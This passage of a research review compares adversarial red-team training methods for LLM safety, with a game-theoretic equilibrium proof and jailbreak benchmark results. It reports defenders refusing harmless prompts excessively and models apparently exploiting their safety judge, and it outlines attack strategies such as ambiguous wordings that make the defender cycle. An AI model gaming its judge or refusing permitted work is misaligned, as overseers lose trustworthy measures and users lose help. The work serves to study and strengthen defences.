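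*MAGIC* strengthens this from the average answer to every answer by using a *subgame perfect* equilibrium. This requires the defender to play a best response to every possible prompt, including those that the attacker never sends. Define an answer as safe if its reward is at least zero. The proof takes one prompt at a time:

1. The defender has a fallback, such as a refusal, with a reward of at least zero.
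2. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the best possible average is the reward *M* of the best single answer.
3. If the defender gave any answer with a reward below *M*, moving its probability to the best answer would raise the average. A best response therefore uses only answers with reward *M*.
4. *M* is at least the fallback's reward, so every answer the defender gives is safe.

The attacker plays no part in these steps. If best responses were exact, the defender would reply to each prompt in the same way whatever the attacker did, and the alternating loop would settle after one round. The earlier cycles arose because the defender had to choose a configuration before seeing the attack, whereas here it sees the prompt first. An attacker is useful in training mainly because nobody can train on every prompt.

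The requirement to respond well to unsent prompts also rules out a solution in which the defender refuses everything. La Malfa and colleagues show that such a defender can be part of a Nash equilibrium of Self-RedTeam's game. If the attacker sends only prompts with no safe and helpful answer, refusing is a best response, and the attacker can do no better against a defender who always refuses. A Nash equilibrium doesn't require the defender to respond well to harmless prompts that the attacker never sends. Under subgame perfection, the defender has to answer a harmless prompt helpfully if doing so earns more than refusing. In practice, these methods include harmless seeds in the training data, and the attacker can't leave them out.

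The guarantee rests on three conditions, and finite training secures none of them completely:

- **A safe fallback for every prompt.** A model can always refuse in principle, but it has to do so in full. An answer that opens with a refusal and then helps anyway is not a fallback.
- **A correct judge.** The proof shows only that the reward is at least zero. If the judge gives a harmful answer a good score, an equilibrium can include that answer.
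- **A best response to every prompt.** MAGIC's training uses 30,000 seeds and samples four answers at a time, only for prompts that its own attacker happens to write. Behaviour on other prompts depends on how well the model generalises.

Test results confirm that the third condition fails. An exact best response under MAGIC's rewards would refuse every recognisably harmful request, but MAGIC's 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender still failed on 19.8% of the disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak benchmark, according to the same judge used in its training.

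The proof leaves out prompts that could have come from either a harmful or a harmless seed. Suppose a fraction *h* of the seeds behind a given wording are harmful. With MAGIC's rewards, refusing earns 1.5*h* + 0.5(1 − *h*) on average, while complying earns −1.5*h* + 1.5(1 − *h*) if complying is unsafe only for harmful seeds. The defender should refuse if *h* is above 1/4. Its best response therefore depends on the attacker's mix of seeds, so a cycle is possible again. The attacker can use this wording for harmful requests until the defender refuses, then for harmless ones until the defender complies.

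### Scores on safety and usefulness

*MAGIC*, Paulus and colleagues, and La Malfa and colleagues each compare a new method with Self-RedTeam on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, on disguised harmful requests. Each cell gives the rate for the original model, then Self-RedTeam, then the new method.

| Benchmark | Tests in *MAGIC* | Tests of AdvGame | Tests of ABS |
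|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 36.5 / 25.5 / 2.3 | 38.6 / 22.0 / 1.2 | 27.9 / 17.8 / 16.9 |
| WildJailbreak | 70.1 / 44.2 / 19.8 | 69.6 / 41.1 / 8.5 | 89.7 / 72.6 / 75.6 |
| DAN | 32.7 / 32.3 / 4.3 | 36.3 / 36.3 / 10.3 | 61.3 / 42.3 / 38.3 |
| HarmBench | 36.3 / 23.7 / 5.5 | 31.6 / 16.8 / 4.7 | 23.4 / 15.6 / 15.6 |

MAGIC and AdvGame outperform Self-RedTeam by a much wider margin than ABS does. The table doesn't show whether MAGIC or AdvGame is better, because the teams used different judges and scoring rules. Even the untrained Qwen model scores about 70% on WildJailbreak in two columns and 90% in the third. *MAGIC* also reports two different figures for its Llama defender on this benchmark, 14.7% in the main results and 28.1% in the ablations.

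These benchmarks use fixed prompts, and attacks that adapt to the defender succeed more often. On HarmBench requests, an automated attack that revises its prompts through tree search succeeded on 63.8% of requests against the original Qwen model and 35.6% against MAGIC's defender. In AdvGame's tests, the success rate of the same type of attack fell from 48.8% to 10.0%. When attacks could take several turns and try ten strategies per request, at least one strategy worked on 85.4% of requests against MAGIC's defender, a small drop from 94.9%.

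The smaller Qwen models mostly kept their general ability after training. AdvGame left accuracy on a broad knowledge test unchanged at 71.8% and raised a score for difficult chat questions from 55.5 to 61.3. MAGIC's 7-billion-parameter defender won 33.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, down slightly from 33.7% before training, but the 14-billion-parameter defender's win rate fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

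Reports differ on how much Self-RedTeam lowers Llama's win rate. Paulus and colleagues trained their own version and found that the win rate fell from 29.9% to 13.1%. *MAGIC* cites figures from Liu and colleagues that show a much smaller fall, from 24.2% to 21.4%. The version trained by Paulus and colleagues may therefore understate what Self-RedTeam can do.

### Does the attacker have to keep learning?

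The main argument for training both sides is that a frozen attacker keeps writing similar prompts, so the defender has little more to learn once it can handle them. An attacker that is also being trained keeps looking for remaining weaknesses. AdvGame and MAGIC both include an experiment with a frozen attacker. They use different benchmarks for the chat score, so that score is comparable only within each pair of rows.

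| Defender | Attacker | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame, Qwen 7B | Learning | 8.5 | 10.3 | 4.7 | 61.3 |
| | Frozen | 16.6 | 15.0 | 5.1 | 61.8 |
| MAGIC, Qwen 7B | Learning | 19.8 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 33.2 |
| | Frozen | 12.7 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 23.5 |
| MAGIC, Llama 8B | Learning | 28.1 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 24.1 |
| | Frozen | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 19.3 |

In AdvGame, training against a learning attacker instead of a frozen one made the defender safer and left its usefulness almost unchanged. In MAGIC, it made the defender more useful, but attacks usually succeeded less often against the defender trained with the frozen attacker. The results may differ partly because AdvGame's frozen attacker had learned only the required output format, whereas MAGIC's had already been trained on 20 ways of rewriting harmful requests.

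A defender can lower attack success by refusing more often, so the MAGIC results don't show which version is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The Llama defender trained against the frozen attacker accepted 68.0% of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, compared with 95.6% for the one trained against the learning attacker. A fair test would compare the two at the same acceptance rate for harmless prompts.

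*MAGIC* also tests a defender trained on plain requests, with no attacker. That defender failed on 2.4% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests, but it accepted 49.6% of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks, down from 99.2% before training. Part of the attacker's value therefore comes from rewriting harmless requests, which teaches the defender that odd wording isn't proof of bad intent.

### Failures observed and failures predicted

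Excessive refusal is the best-documented failure. It occurred in the two MAGIC ablations and in AdvGame on Llama, where acceptance of harmless prompts that resemble attacks fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues describe the loss of compliance as slight, which fits their Qwen result of 94.4% but not the Llama result.

The experiments also produced narrow attackers. *MAGIC* tracked the attacker's methods during training and found that an attacker without preparatory training relied mainly on a few of them. An attacker first trained on varied attacks went on to use a broader range, including new combinations. Preparatory training also solved the problem that standard models often refuse to write attacks. For Llama, Paulus and colleagues instead used an attacker that others had modified to remove its tendency to refuse.

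A defender learns to resist only the kinds of attack its attacker writes, even when the attacker is skilled. AdvGame's penalty keeps its attacker close to readable language, so automated attacks that add unreadable strings of characters act like a held-out attack family. Against these, AdvGame's Qwen defender failed on 25.3% of requests and Self-RedTeam failed on 23.4%. Against attacks that rewrite the request in ordinary language, the failure rate was 7.2% for AdvGame and 37.2% for Self-RedTeam.

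The models probably exploit the judge, but this is harder to prove. When Paulus and colleagues replaced pairwise comparisons with numerical scores, training rewards looked better, but attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. They suggest that the models had learned to exploit the scores.

MAGIC's results raise a similar concern, because the measured improvement depends on the judge. On HarmBench's plain harmful requests, the original Qwen model failed about 25% of the time whether Qwen3Guard or GPT-4o scored it. After training with Qwen3Guard as the judge, the failure rate was 1.9% under Qwen3Guard but 13.4% under GPT-4o. *MAGIC* attributes such differences to GPT-4o's more detailed and rigorous scoring. Self-RedTeam, which trained with a different classifier, shows a similar gap, with 4.7% under Qwen3Guard and 19.4% under GPT-4o, so the defenders may have learned to satisfy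 safety classifiers in general rather than Qwen3Guard in particular.

In some ABS runs, the model collapsed into nonsense, producing long rows of exclamation marks. This resembles the gibberish that Paulus and colleagues expect from zero-sum training, but La Malfa and colleagues attribute it to unstable adapters.

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, MAGIC and ABS all train the defender against the current attacker, so it could lose its resistance to attacks that no longer appear, though this remains mainly a prediction. *MAGIC* tested for something that could reveal such forgetting by pitting attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. It reports that results gradually stabilise and does not report a return of old weaknesses. If forgetting proves to be a problem, adapters would reduce the storage needed to keep a population of old opponents. Forty of the smaller ABS adapters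 for the 7-billion-parameter model contain 3.2 billion parameters in total, less than half of one full model.

**Cycling** is also unconfirmed. MAGIC stopped training at step 200, after about 13 switches between the two models, which leaves little time for a long cycle to repeat. AdvGame normally generates its training texts with a moving average of each model's recent weights, and it was unstable without this safeguard. When Paulus and colleagues used the latest weights instead, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. This resembles no-regret methods, whose averages converge while their latest strategies don't, but the convergence theorems for those methods don't apply because averaging weights is different from playing a mix of past strategies. The instability also isn't necessarily a cycle.

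### Distance to equilibrium

The papers on AdvGame, MAGIC and ABS report benchmark scores and matches between trained models, but no equilibrium gap. *MAGIC* comes closest, concluding from matches between different training stages that the game approaches an equilibrium, but those matches include only attackers that the training had already produced. To estimate the gap, the developers would have to freeze the final defender and train new attackers against it, then freeze the final attacker and train new defenders against it. As with the network defences, failing to find a better attacker or defender would be only weak evidence that none exists.

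On 600 harmful requests, MAGIC's trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time against the defender it was trained with, while the untrained attacker succeeded 10.5% of the time. This difference could be due to chance. Against the original Qwen model, however, the trained attacker succeeded 58.0% of the time and the untrained attacker 37.3%. The defender had therefore adapted to the trained attacker, which had not found an effective way to counter it.

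At the equilibrium in MAGIC's theorem, no prompt produces an unsafe answer. In MAGIC's tests, however, the strongest automated attack found a successful prompt for 54.7% of the HarmBench requests, as judged by GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's judgments are roughly right, the trained defender is far from this equilibrium. AdvGame's equilibrium permits occasional failures and keeps attackers close to readable text, so the 25.3% success rate of unreadable attacks doesn't directly measure how far its defender is from equilibrium.
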